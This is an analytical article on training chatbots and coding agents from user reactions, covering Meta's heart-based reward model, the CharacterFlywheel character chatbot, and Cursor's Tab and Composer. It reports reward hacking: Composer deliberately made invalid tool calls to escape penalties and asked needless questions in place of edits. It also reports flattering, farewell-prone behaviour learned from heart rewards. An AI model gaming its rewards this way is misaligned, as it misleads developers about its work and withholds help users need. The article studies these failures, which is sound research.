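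| Reaction | Change in the odds of retention for each 10-point rise in the reaction's share |
|---|---|
| Heart | × 1.08 |
| Thumbs-up | × 1.05 |
| Thumbs-down | × 0.93 |

A user who puts a heart on one of ten messages has a share of 10%. If 30% of users with no hearts come back, the first row implies that 31.6% of users with a 10% share do. Thumbs-down ratings were about as strongly associated with retention as hearts were, but in the opposite direction.

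These links don't show that getting more hearts makes users stay. People who already enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often. The best result in Meta's live test was a rise from 0.1% to 0.128% in the share of messages that received a heart. Even if the link were entirely causal, that rise would increase the odds of retention by only about 0.02%, which is too little to matter.

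### Turning rare hearts into a reward

The training data consisted of one million responses, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation and a label for whether it had received a heart. Only about 1 in 1,000 responses naturally received one, so a classifier could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. The researchers therefore upsampled hearts to 10% of the data, which would take about 100 million messages if all 100,000 hearts were different. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to estimate the probability of a heart, and named this reward model P[Love].

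Upsampling inflates the scores. Live traffic has 999 messages without a heart for every one with a heart, while the training data has nine. Suppose P[Love] gives a group of responses a score of 0.5, meaning that half of the similar responses in the training data have hearts. Live traffic has 111 times as many responses without a heart for each one with a heart (999 / 9), so the real chance of a heart would be 1 in 112, or about 0.9%.

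Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, give the general correction. If γ is the score and π₀ is the share of messages without a heart that the training data keeps, the real probability is

$$p = \frac{\pi_0\,\gamma}{1-\gamma+\pi_0\,\gamma}$$

Here π₀ is 9/999, or about 0.009. The same formula applies if the developer repeats the hearted messages instead of discarding other messages, since only the proportions matter.

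| P[Love] score | Real chance of a heart |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 7.5% |
| 0.99 | 47% |

The correction never changes which of two responses scores higher, so it makes no difference when a developer only needs the best of several candidates. It does matter when scores are averaged. In an average of raw scores, a response scoring 0.9 counts nine times as much as one scoring 0.1, but it is expected to earn 75 times as many hearts. The average therefore gives too little weight to the few responses that attract most of the hearts.

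Phelps and colleagues warn that the formula corrects only for the sampling, not for other errors in the model's probabilities. It also assumes that every message without a heart had the same chance of entering the training data. Standard accuracy measures can hide the inflation. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) balanced five datasets by discarding examples of the more common class. The average error in the predicted probabilities rose from 0.052 to 0.186, while AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, fell only from 0.850 to 0.839. P[Love] had an AUC of 0.85 on conversations from after its training period, so it ranked messages well, but AUC does not measure whether its probabilities were right.

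Some of that ranking ability must come from recognising kinds of conversation. Hearts clustered in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, so a model could do fairly well by spotting those topics. The researchers ran a simulation to check that unpaired labels can also teach a model to compare answers to the same prompt. They took pairs of answers from Anthropic's public helpfulness data, discarded one of each pair at random, and labelled the other good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was about 3% less accurate at picking the better answer than one trained on the pairs, and the gap narrowed with more data. But the random discards spread good and bad labels evenly over the prompts, so the simulation left out the clustering that makes real hearts hard to interpret.

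The researchers also tested P[Love] on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts. They compared each version's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts with the change in how often users gave hearts in a live test, and found a correlation of 0.95. Ten versions is a small sample, but even the low end of the usual 95% confidence interval, about 0.80 to 0.99, is a strong correlation. Han and colleagues suggest using P[Love] to block releases that would lose hearts, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They caution that slow outcomes such as retention are much harder to predict from individual responses.

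### What more hearts cost

A model that predicts user reactions well can still be a poor training target, because training favors high-scoring responses whether or not they deserve their scores. Han and colleagues combined P[Love] with two reward models trained on annotators' comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each had its own set of prompts. For each prompt, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote four responses, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely. A KL penalty limited how far the model could drift.

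Chai chose one of four candidate responses, which could make a given response at most four times as likely. Meta updated the model after each set of four responses and used the updated model to write the next four, so the effect could build up over about 10,000 training steps.

The researchers trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, with helpfulness weighted at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three. They then randomly assigned users to a version, with at least a million prompts for each.

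| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Heart rate compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

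In a million messages, the baseline would get about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The 95% interval for the gain over the baseline is 0.7% to 18.7% for the moderate version and 18.7% to 37.4% for the aggressive version. These intervals were calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. The uncertainty is therefore probably larger, and the moderate version's gain may not be real.

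P[Love] correctly predicted an increase in heart reactions, even after the chatbots had been trained to raise its score. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, somewhat more than the rates of heart reactions did.

The researchers report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages mean little, because a reward score has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would leave all the preferences unchanged but shrink the larger fall to about 2%. The differences between scores are more informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 means that the baseline's answer would be preferred about 56% of the time. The moderate version's gap of 0.07 gives 52%.

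The aggressive version therefore received 280 more hearts per million messages, but its answers were slightly less helpful across the whole set of test prompts. This loss may not be entirely specific to hearts. Giving them a weight of 0.3 reduced helpfulness from 70% of the total weight to 54%, so any third objective with that weight might have lowered the helpfulness score somewhat.

### Why the model learned to say goodbye

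People often give a heart as a conversation ends, perhaps to thank the chatbot for the whole conversation. The log attaches the heart only to the last message, which is often a farewell. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart as the average message. P[Love] learned this pattern, and training then led the chatbot to say goodbye in conversations that were not ending.

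One heart-trained model answered a greeting with a farewell. The aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Chai's continuation label would have discouraged all this, since it counts the end of a conversation as a failure.

A farewell at the end of a good conversation and a farewell in reply to gibberish use much the same words. P[Love] could use the earlier turns to tell them apart, but the log would contain few cases of an assistant saying goodbye for no reason. The separate prompt sets made the problem worse, because responses scored by P[Love] did not also need to score well for helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a high P[Love] score only when the same response also scores well for helpfulness. That should still allow a farewell when the user is leaving.

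The farewells were the most obvious symptom, but they can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. The aggressive version used "bye" in about 2.1% more of its messages than the baseline. If each of those messages was twice as likely to get a heart as an average one, they would raise the rate of heart reactions by about 2%, whereas the researchers measured a 28% increase. Unprompted farewells probably get fewer hearts than that, so they would contribute even less.

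Most of the gain must have come from something else, probably tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their average length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. P[Love] was poor at distinguishing accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and the researchers concluded it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. Excessive cheerfulness is harder to correct than the word "bye", which a developer could remove with a simple filter, because someone has to judge how much is too much.

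### Silence and refusals

P[Love] also gave low scores to refusals, including correct ones. A user who is refused something harmful has little reason to send a heart, and the people who benefit from a good refusal often aren't in the conversation to react to it.

The labels add to the problem because they count every message without a heart as a negative example. On the view taken in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, the heart rate is the share of users who like a response multiplied by the share of those users who act on it. With invented numbers:

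| Response | Users who like it | Of those, how many send a heart | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer about tax | 90% | 1 in 3,000 | 0.03% |
| Cheerful farewell | 60% | 1 in 300 | 0.2% |
| Justified refusal | 10% | 1 in 3,000 | 0.003% |

The farewell gets almost seven times as many hearts as the tax answer, although fewer users like it, so even a perfect predictor of hearts would rank the farewell first.

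The researchers tried filtering the training data with a small safety classifier, but it hardly helped. One likely reason is that removing harmful answers that users had liked still left the refusals without hearts. They ultimately left the data unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward. Safety violations still rose from 11.4% to nearly 13% in both heart-trained versions. Tripling the weight on hearts did not increase violations further, so the rise may partly reflect random differences between training runs.

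### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Nie and colleagues worked on a different product, in which users create, share and chat with AI characters. Their process, CharacterFlywheel, produced 15 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Versions 1 to 7 came before the public launch in July 2024, and versions 8 to 15 followed over the next nine months. For each new version, the team collected recent conversations, had annotators compare responses, retrained the reward models and then trained the chatbot.

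The main reward came from annotators' judgments of which response was more engaging. The team also trained models to predict five user reactions:

- continuing the conversation within ten minutes;
- giving a heart;
- giving a thumbs-up;
- giving a thumbs-down;
- writing a comment about the response.

Only the predictions of whether a user would continue the chat and whether they would give a thumbs-up were reliable enough to use. In a small study, both largely agreed with the annotator-trained reward model about which versions of the chatbot were better. Nie and colleagues still judged all such models unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, and they name four biases.

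The first is delayed feedback. Suppose a user asks for a holiday plan, the chatbot asks about the budget, and the user gives a thumbs-up to the plan that follows. The log records the question as a failure and the plan as a success, even though the question may be why the plan was good. The thumbs model came to prefer long, immediate answers over clarifying questions.

Meta AI's goodbyes reflect an ending bias in user feedback. Users often give a thumbs-up as a conversation ends, when thanks and good wishes are common, so the reward model learns to give flattery higher scores. The researchers compare this to the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025.

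The ratio of positive to negative labels also varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can then predict the labels well by recognising the use, without judging the response. Earlier turns are a similar confounder, because the model relies on how happy the user seemed in them. If a user has been delighted for ten messages, the model still gives a dull eleventh response a high score.

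Of these biases, uneven ratios and confounding context do limited direct harm when training compares responses to the same prompt, as in Chai's choice among four, because they shift all the scores together. The exception is a response that changes the apparent use, for instance by turning a practical question into a flirtation. Delayed feedback and the ending bias do more harm because they affect the ranking, favouring some responses to the same prompt over others.

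Differences between prompts do cause trouble when a developer uses scores to choose prompts. The team first looked for difficult prompts by picking those with low average scores from the annotator-trained reward model. Longer conversations got lower scores regardless of quality, so this method picked four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. The team then switched to prompts whose responses varied widely in score.

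### Using reactions to choose examples

Nie and colleagues used predicted user reactions to help choose training examples, rather than rewarding the chatbot for them. For each user prompt, a model wrote several responses. The reward model ranked them, and the best one became a training example if its score passed a threshold. The ranking also used, as additional scores, predictions of whether the user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up.

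This limits the harm because a response can be selected only if the model samples it. Suppose 1% of responses contain a needless farewell and the model writes eight per prompt. At least one of the eight will contain a farewell for 7.7% of prompts, so even selecting by a score that always favoured farewells could not produce them more often than that.

The protection weakens if the process repeats. If the next version copied those examples exactly and its responses were selected using the same faulty score, farewells could reach 47% of the selected responses. The team rebuilt its examples for each version from recent user conversations, so a bias could in principle build up this way. Annotators' preferences remained the main part of the ranking, which should slow the buildup considerably.

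Bad habits also came from sources other than the reward model. In one experiment, the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model so that it couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. This copying may also have contributed to Meta AI's repeated goodbyes, since each farewell became part of the text the model was continuing.

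### Version 12 and the 65% ceiling

The team tested each public version on randomly chosen users for seven days. They measured breadth, the average share of days on which people used the characters, and depth, the average amount of use among people who used them at all. Before release, they also calculated a win rate, which is how often the reward model preferred the new version's response to the old one's. They calculated it separately for conversations from the public and from internal testers.

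| Version | Win rate, public | Win rate, internal | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

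Version 12 had the highest win rate on public conversations and the worst result for depth. The fall in depth is unlikely to be chance, but it could be very small, since the interval runs from −5.6% to −0.2%. Nie and colleagues blame overfitting, meaning the chatbot had learned to exploit errors in a reward model that was reliable only for responses like those in its training data.

Other results support that explanation. The September 2024 reward model correctly predicted annotators' choices in 72.5% of comparisons from its own period, but only 57.2% of those from the next batch in October. Reward models had also overestimated progress before the launch, scoring each new version above the last in 54% to 58% of cases, while human judges preferred the new version in only 50% to 53%. A win rate above 70% was therefore more likely to come from a fault in the reward model than from a sudden improvement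 in quality.

After version 12, the team decided to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally near 60%. The published figures only weakly support a ceiling of exactly 65%. Versions 11 and 14 exceeded it on public conversations, at 66.5% and 68.1%, and both clearly increased engagement. A second reward model, which compared two responses directly, put version 12's win rate at 66.8% and version 14's at 64.0%. On that measure, the ceiling separates the failed version 12 from the successful version 14, but only narrowly.

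A large gap between win rates in the two kinds of conversation looks like a better warning. The gap was 27 points for version 12, and the next largest was 11 points, for version 14. But only one version failed, so we can't be very certain of any threshold.

Version 12's failure is weak evidence about thumbs data in particular and better evidence about optimizing any learned reward too far. The reward model that the researchers blame learned mainly from annotators' comparisons, and they published no test of the same version with and without predicted user reactions. They still cite version 12 as one reason for not using such predictions as a direct reward.

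The versions also differed in many ways besides their rewards. In a separate test, letting users ask for pictures increased breadth by 1.7% over a text-only chatbot, as much as the whole gain for version 9.

### Direct reward or selection

Han's team concluded that a model can train directly on hearts if hearts are given a small enough weight relative to helpfulness and safety. Nie's team concluded that predicted reactions should only help select examples. Nie's team published later, but version 12 dates from November 2024, before the work on hearts appeared.

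The two methods are more similar than these conclusions suggest, since both generate several responses and train on the best. In the work on heart reactions, the best response to each of P[Love]'s own prompts was the one with the highest P[Love] score, and training repeated this step thousands of times. In CharacterFlywheel, predicted reactions only helped choose a set of examples for each new version.

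Han's experiment is the stronger test, because its three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. It also supports one of the main objections from Nie's team, because the ending bias produced the sort of behaviour they warned about. Nie's team gives no comparable measurement of training a chatbot directly on predicted thumbs. To settle the disagreement, a developer would have to train one model with a reaction as the reward and another with the same reaction as a selection score, then judge both on something other than reactions.

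Until someone does this, selection seems the safer choice, because it gives a model less opportunity to exploit a faulty score and lets a developer inspect the chosen examples before training on them. Both teams also found predicted reactions useful for comparing whole versions of a chatbot on the same prompts.

The teams also disagree about which reaction to use. For the assistant, hearts had the strongest link with retention, but the team working on characters tried predicting hearts and then abandoned that signal. Either result may not apply to a product where people use reactions differently.

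### What engagement leaves out

Both teams judged success partly by how much people used or reacted to their chatbots. CharacterFlywheel's depth measure can rise when people leave, because it includes only those who remain active. For example, if 50 users send ten messages each and another 50 send two each, the average is six. If the second group leaves, the average rises to ten, although the total falls from 600 messages to 500. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both measures.

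Neither measure detects a lost skill if users don't notice the loss or don't need the skill. At launch, the characters' model scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the baseline Llama model. On one programming test it scored 66.6%, compared with 86.0%. These lower scores may matter little for a fictional friend, but the same training would be a poor choice for a general assistant.

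Engagement also does not show whether people benefit. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in randomised trials with 3,534 people in the UK, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a Llama model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with users more or less strongly, for example by showing emotion and interest in them. In the main trial, they asked 2,028 participants to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

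People at first rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. If the decline was steady, the advantage was still between 9 and 10 points after five sessions. A seven-day test like Meta's would therefore have covered the period when the advantage was largest.

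People did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, and a month of conversations with them had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health. But participants became more attached to these versions and more interested in future AI companionship. Across the trial, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person developed this pattern.

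This weakens the case for validating hearts with retention, because people may return to a chatbot they enjoy less than before. The trial does not show that heart-trained models have the same effect, because its relationship-seeking versions did more than adopt a cheerful tone. But hearts increased most in companionship and relationship support, where attachment seems most likely.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less contact with other people. As with the similar finding about Character.AI users, lower well-being may instead lead people to use AI companions. But if companionship is the cause, a user who spends an evening chatting with the AI rather than seeing friends would improve both of CharacterFlywheel's engagement measures.

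## Cursor: training on code suggestions that users accept or reject

Hearts and return visits are weak evidence that an answer helped the user, whereas a programmer who accepts a line of code has to build on it and often learns within minutes whether it works. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in language models, has trained two models on reactions from live users. Tab suggests the next edit while the programmer types. Composer is an agent that carries out whole tasks, editing several files and running commands.

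### A reaction to every suggestion

Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows a suggestion, which the user can accept by pressing the Tab key.

Every user who sees a suggestion gives feedback on it, because continuing to type counts as a rejection. This fills the biggest gap in thumbs data, which is the missing feedback from users who never click. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied logs from GitHub Copilot, a similar tool, in which 535 programmers accepted about a fifth of some 169,000 suggestions. Chai's users retried a similar share of responses, so each reaction to a suggestion can provide about as much information as a retry label.

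Acceptances are a clearer signal than rejections. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) counts a suggestion as cancelled only if the user presses escape, clicks or moves the cursor, because these actions are more likely to signal frustration than continuing to type. Some users who keep typing may not have looked at the suggestion. In earlier work, Mozannar's team asked 21 programmers to label what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared. Adding those labels raised the accuracy of a model that predicted acceptance from 62% to 84%.

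Acceptance also depends on the user's habits. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to involve developers and projects with high past acceptance rates. Seniority matters too: Cursor reports that less experienced developers accept Tab's code more readily than their senior colleagues do, and that the reverse holds for code written by agents. A single acceptance, like a thumbs-up, therefore reflects both the quality of the suggestion and the leniency of the user.

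### When a suggestion is worth showing

Wrong suggestions distract programmers, so a completion tool also has to learn when to show nothing. In 2022, Copilot used a separate small model for this, which scored each situation on 11 features and skipped the suggestion if the score was below 15%. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described training Tab itself to stay silent. Their simplified reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average

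$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing a suggestion therefore beats silence only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. For any reward *a* and penalty *b*, the threshold is

$$p > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

Doubling the penalty to 0.5 would raise the threshold to 40%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to make more suggestions.

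The 25% is only an illustration. Mozannar and colleagues derive the threshold from the programmer's time. Let *V* be the time to check a suggestion, *L* any wait for it, *W* the time to write the code by hand, and *E* the time to fix the suggestion after accepting it. Showing the suggestion takes *V* + *L* + *pE* + (1 − *p*)*W* on average, and hiding it takes *W*, so showing it saves time if

$$p > \frac{V+L}{W-E}$$

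If checking a suggestion takes 3 seconds, writing the code by hand takes 20 and fixing the suggestion takes 8, with no wait, the threshold is 3/(20 − 8), or 25%. If fixing takes 14 seconds, the threshold is 50%. These times are hard to predict, and the researchers' best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time. The time needed to fix a hidden bug is even harder to predict, because the work may come weeks later and fall on someone else.

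### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method. The model chooses partly at random, and training makes choices that earned a positive reward more probable and choices that earned a negative reward less probable. If *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* the model's choice and *R* the reward, the average reward *J* rises fastest in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

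The average has to be over choices the current model makes. Suppose Tab shows a certain kind of suggestion 80% of the time, users mostly reject it, and an update cuts this to 20%. The old log contains the suggestion four times as often as the new model makes it, so reusing that log without a correction would discourage the suggestion four times too strongly.

Cursor therefore releases each new version to users before computing the next update. At the time of the post, a release and the data collection after it took 1.5 to 2 hours, which allowed 12 to 16 rounds a day. Even with fresh data, the model always receives a reward of zero when it makes no suggestion. Once it has nearly stopped making some kind of suggestion, the data contain little evidence about whether users would now accept suggestions of that kind.

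### Fewer suggestions, more of them accepted

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Jackson and colleagues don't give the base acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, as seems likely, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new one would make 79 suggestions, of which users would accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. Users benefit from dismissing fewer bad suggestions, but the figures do not show that the model writes better code.

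Silence alone can raise an acceptance rate a long way. Mozannar and colleagues calculated that a filter could have hidden 53% of Copilot's suggestions, 91% of which users had rejected. That would raise the acceptance rate from 22.5% to about 38%, but it would also hide a fifth of the suggestions that users had accepted. (The paper's own figure is 45.6%, because its formula undercounts these lost acceptances.)

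Rewarding acceptance can also favour partial suggestions over complete ones. If each line of a ten-line suggestion has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole suggestion has about a 60% chance. If users accept correct code and reject incorrect code, the full suggestion earns an average of 0.35 under Tab's simplified reward, while ten one-line suggestions earn an average of 0.70 each.

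To test for this bias, Mozannar and colleagues trained a model to predict whether users would accept a suggestion. They then used it to score correct solutions to 164 programming problems, with each solution cut off at every possible point. When the prompt already contained some code, the highest-scoring version ended within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems and was a single token for at least 40.

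GitHub's *The road to better completions* acknowledges that its early focus on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple suggestions. The company now also counts how many accepted characters remain in the code. An early version of its reinforcement learning instead led the model to pad completions with comments, and GitHub had to penalise the padding.

### Composer and the value of doing nothing

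One keystroke is too little feedback to judge an agent that makes dozens of edits. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes two measures that Cursor uses to compare versions of the software around its agents. The first is the share of the agent's code still in the project after fixed intervals. The second uses a language model to judge from the user's next message whether the agent succeeded. A request for the next feature suggests success, and a pasted error report suggests failure.

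*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes training Composer on similar reactions. In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens of live use, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model. If the new version passes a set of tests, Cursor releases it. A round takes about five hours.

In a live comparison, this training made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and reduced follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction by 3.13%. Cursor published no margins of error. Both measures seem close to what the training rewarded, so they are weak evidence of a broader improvement.

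Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding any training example that contained an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example brought no penalty. The team fixed this by treating invalid calls as failures.

In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are often useful, but the reward did not penalize asking too many. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the team noticed and changed the reward.

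The reasoning behind Tab's threshold explains both habits. If attempting a task would earn an average reward of −0.2, any option that earns zero is better. Tab could earn zero by staying silent, which Cursor wanted, but Composer could do so by making a broken call or asking an unnecessary question.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but easier to catch, because real users object when they don't get what they need. This works for failures that users notice, and broken calls and missing edits are also easy to count. But a security hole in working code might draw no complaint and stay in the project, so training would reward it. Simulated tasks do not remove the problem either. Cursor found more reward hacking when it trained Composer 2.5 on synthetic tasks scored by tests.

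### How much accepted code survives

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *The RealHumanEval* that programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted, then delete it. Davalos and Zhang (2026) reanalysed the logs of that experiment in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* and found that programmers kept only 13.7% of accepted completions intact to the end of the task and discarded 62.2%. The tasks were short and the models are now old.

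*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) found less waste in the everyday work of 1,141 developers, who abandoned 31% of accepted completions within 15 minutes. The sample includes only completions whose later edits the researchers could trace, so the share could differ for completions in general. Still, in both studies, a reward given at acceptance would have counted a lot of soon-deleted code as a success.

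The RealHumanEval experiment also measured whether the tools saved time. The researchers randomly assigned most of the 243 participants to work with a particular model or without one. Participants without a model took 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Completions accepted | Change in time per task |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 9% | +10 seconds |
| CodeLlama 34B | 5% | −64 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | −78 seconds |

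The larger CodeLlama saved more time than the smaller one, although users accepted fewer of its completions. This is only suggestive, because the times also include people who used the models through chat, and both the difference in acceptance and the larger model's time saving could be due to chance. How long accepted code stayed in the editor matched the time savings better than acceptance rates did, and the smaller CodeLlama did worst on both time saved and how long its code stayed.

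### Kept code can still be bad code

Whether users keep code is a better signal than whether they accept it, but they also keep more code when they stop checking it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers used coding agents. Of the agents' code, 59.4% reached a commit, a saved change to the project. The researchers also ran an automated security scanner on the commits.

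| Who wrote the committed code | Agent's code that reached a commit | New vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | – | 0.12 |
| Human and agent | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| Agent, over 99% | 65.0% | 0.47 |

Developers kept the most agent code in the sessions with the most vulnerabilities per line. Baumann and colleagues note that higher retention may reflect better code or less scrutiny. People may also delegate different kinds of task, so the table does not prove that inattention caused the vulnerabilities. But training a model to maximise retention would give the highest reward to the sessions in the last row.

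In *Tab, Tab, Bug*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers who use editors that suggest the next edit, as Tab does. Although 81.1% had noticed security problems in the suggestions, only 12.3% explicitly checked for them, and 32.0% skimmed the code or rarely examined it.

Damage to maintainability takes longer to appear. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 807 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Adopters added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from an automated code checker rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases persisted. The study shows that developers can keep using a tool while problems build up in their code, but it covers Cursor as a whole and its data ends in August 2025, so it does not measure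 the effect of the training described here.

Other evidence is more favourable to agents. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed code after open-source projects had merged it. At any given time, lines attributed to agents were about 17% less likely to be modified than human-written lines. The advantage varied with the agent, the date and the method of calculation. The same researchers returned to the measurement problem in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026). Merged code has also passed a stricter check than a suggestion accepted with the Tab key, and it can remain unchanged because it works well or because nobody has looked at it again.

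A model developer could wait longer before assigning a reward, but training needs fresh data. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour, which fits into a five-hour round. If Cursor waited 30 days for bugs to emerge, the feedback could concern a model 144 versions old. Automated tests are faster, but they catch only the faults that someone thought to test for. GitHub plans to refine its rewards for code that builds and passes tests.

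## Public chat logs: complaints and corrections in users' next messages

People talking to a general assistant often say what they think of its response, whereas programmers show what they think of code by keeping or deleting it. A message such as "that's not what I asked, I wanted metric units" shows both that the user is dissatisfied and why. Zhang and colleagues had a language model predict such remarks, while other researchers have collected remarks that people typed.

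Companies keep most chat logs private, so this research relies on two public collections of about a million conversations each. WildChat contains conversations that users of a free chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's models, agreed to share. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where people try out and compare models. Its conversations are shorter and less like everyday use than WildChat's, and it has more ill-defined tasks.

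### Recognising a complaint

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted the feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M into five kinds. One author read 300 conversations, of which 223 remained after offensive and non-English ones were removed. About a third of the 223 contained feedback, with 101 cases in all.

| What the user does | Example | Cases |
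|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for something the answer lacked | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "You're wrong" | 13 |
| Praises or thanks the model | "Thank you" | 9 |

Praise is rare probably because it gains the user nothing, while a complaint may bring a better answer.

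Estimates of how common feedback is depend heavily on what researchers count. In WildChat, one team using GPT-4 found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 12.8% of conversations with more than one exchange. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* used GPT-4o and classified 26.5% of user messages as new attempts with feedback and 1.25% as praise. After the fifth turn, new attempts with feedback made up 83% of messages. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reviewed 34 random WildChat conversations by hand and counted feedback in 30 of the second messages, but the sample is small and the definition of feedback includes any request for missing information.

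Not every follow-up is a complaint. Someone who asks for a recipe and then for a shopping list may have liked the recipe. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which describes a way to steer a model with users' feedback, assumes only that a user's intervention improves the next response on average. In any one case, the model may misunderstand the feedback, the follow-up may move on to the next step of the task, or the user may have changed goals.

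Language models have been unreliable at finding feedback. The model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used flagged 134 passages in the hand-read conversations. Only 58 matched the 101 real cases, although many of the others were debatable. The model never confused praise with complaint. When they asked it to rate satisfaction from 1 to 5 without the five categories, it returned 693 passages, none of which matched a real case. It often picked the user's original request, which came before any answer.

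*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* used GPT-4o-mini with a better prompt to label every message in a conversation. About 61% of the messages that the model flagged contained feedback, but it flagged only 36% of all the messages that contained feedback.

### WildFeedback: from a complaint to a preference pair

A complaint identifies a bad answer, but DPO also needs a better one. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write the better answer, based on what the user had said.

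1. They took a list of nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or following the model's advice, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision or pointing out a factual error. An earlier project had used GPT-4 to derive these rubrics from conversations that users had rated with thumbs.
2. GPT-4 applied the rubrics to every user message. Of 148,715 WildChat conversations with more than one exchange, 13,582 contained dissatisfaction and 5,447 contained satisfaction.
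3. GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted, for example "concise and direct answers".
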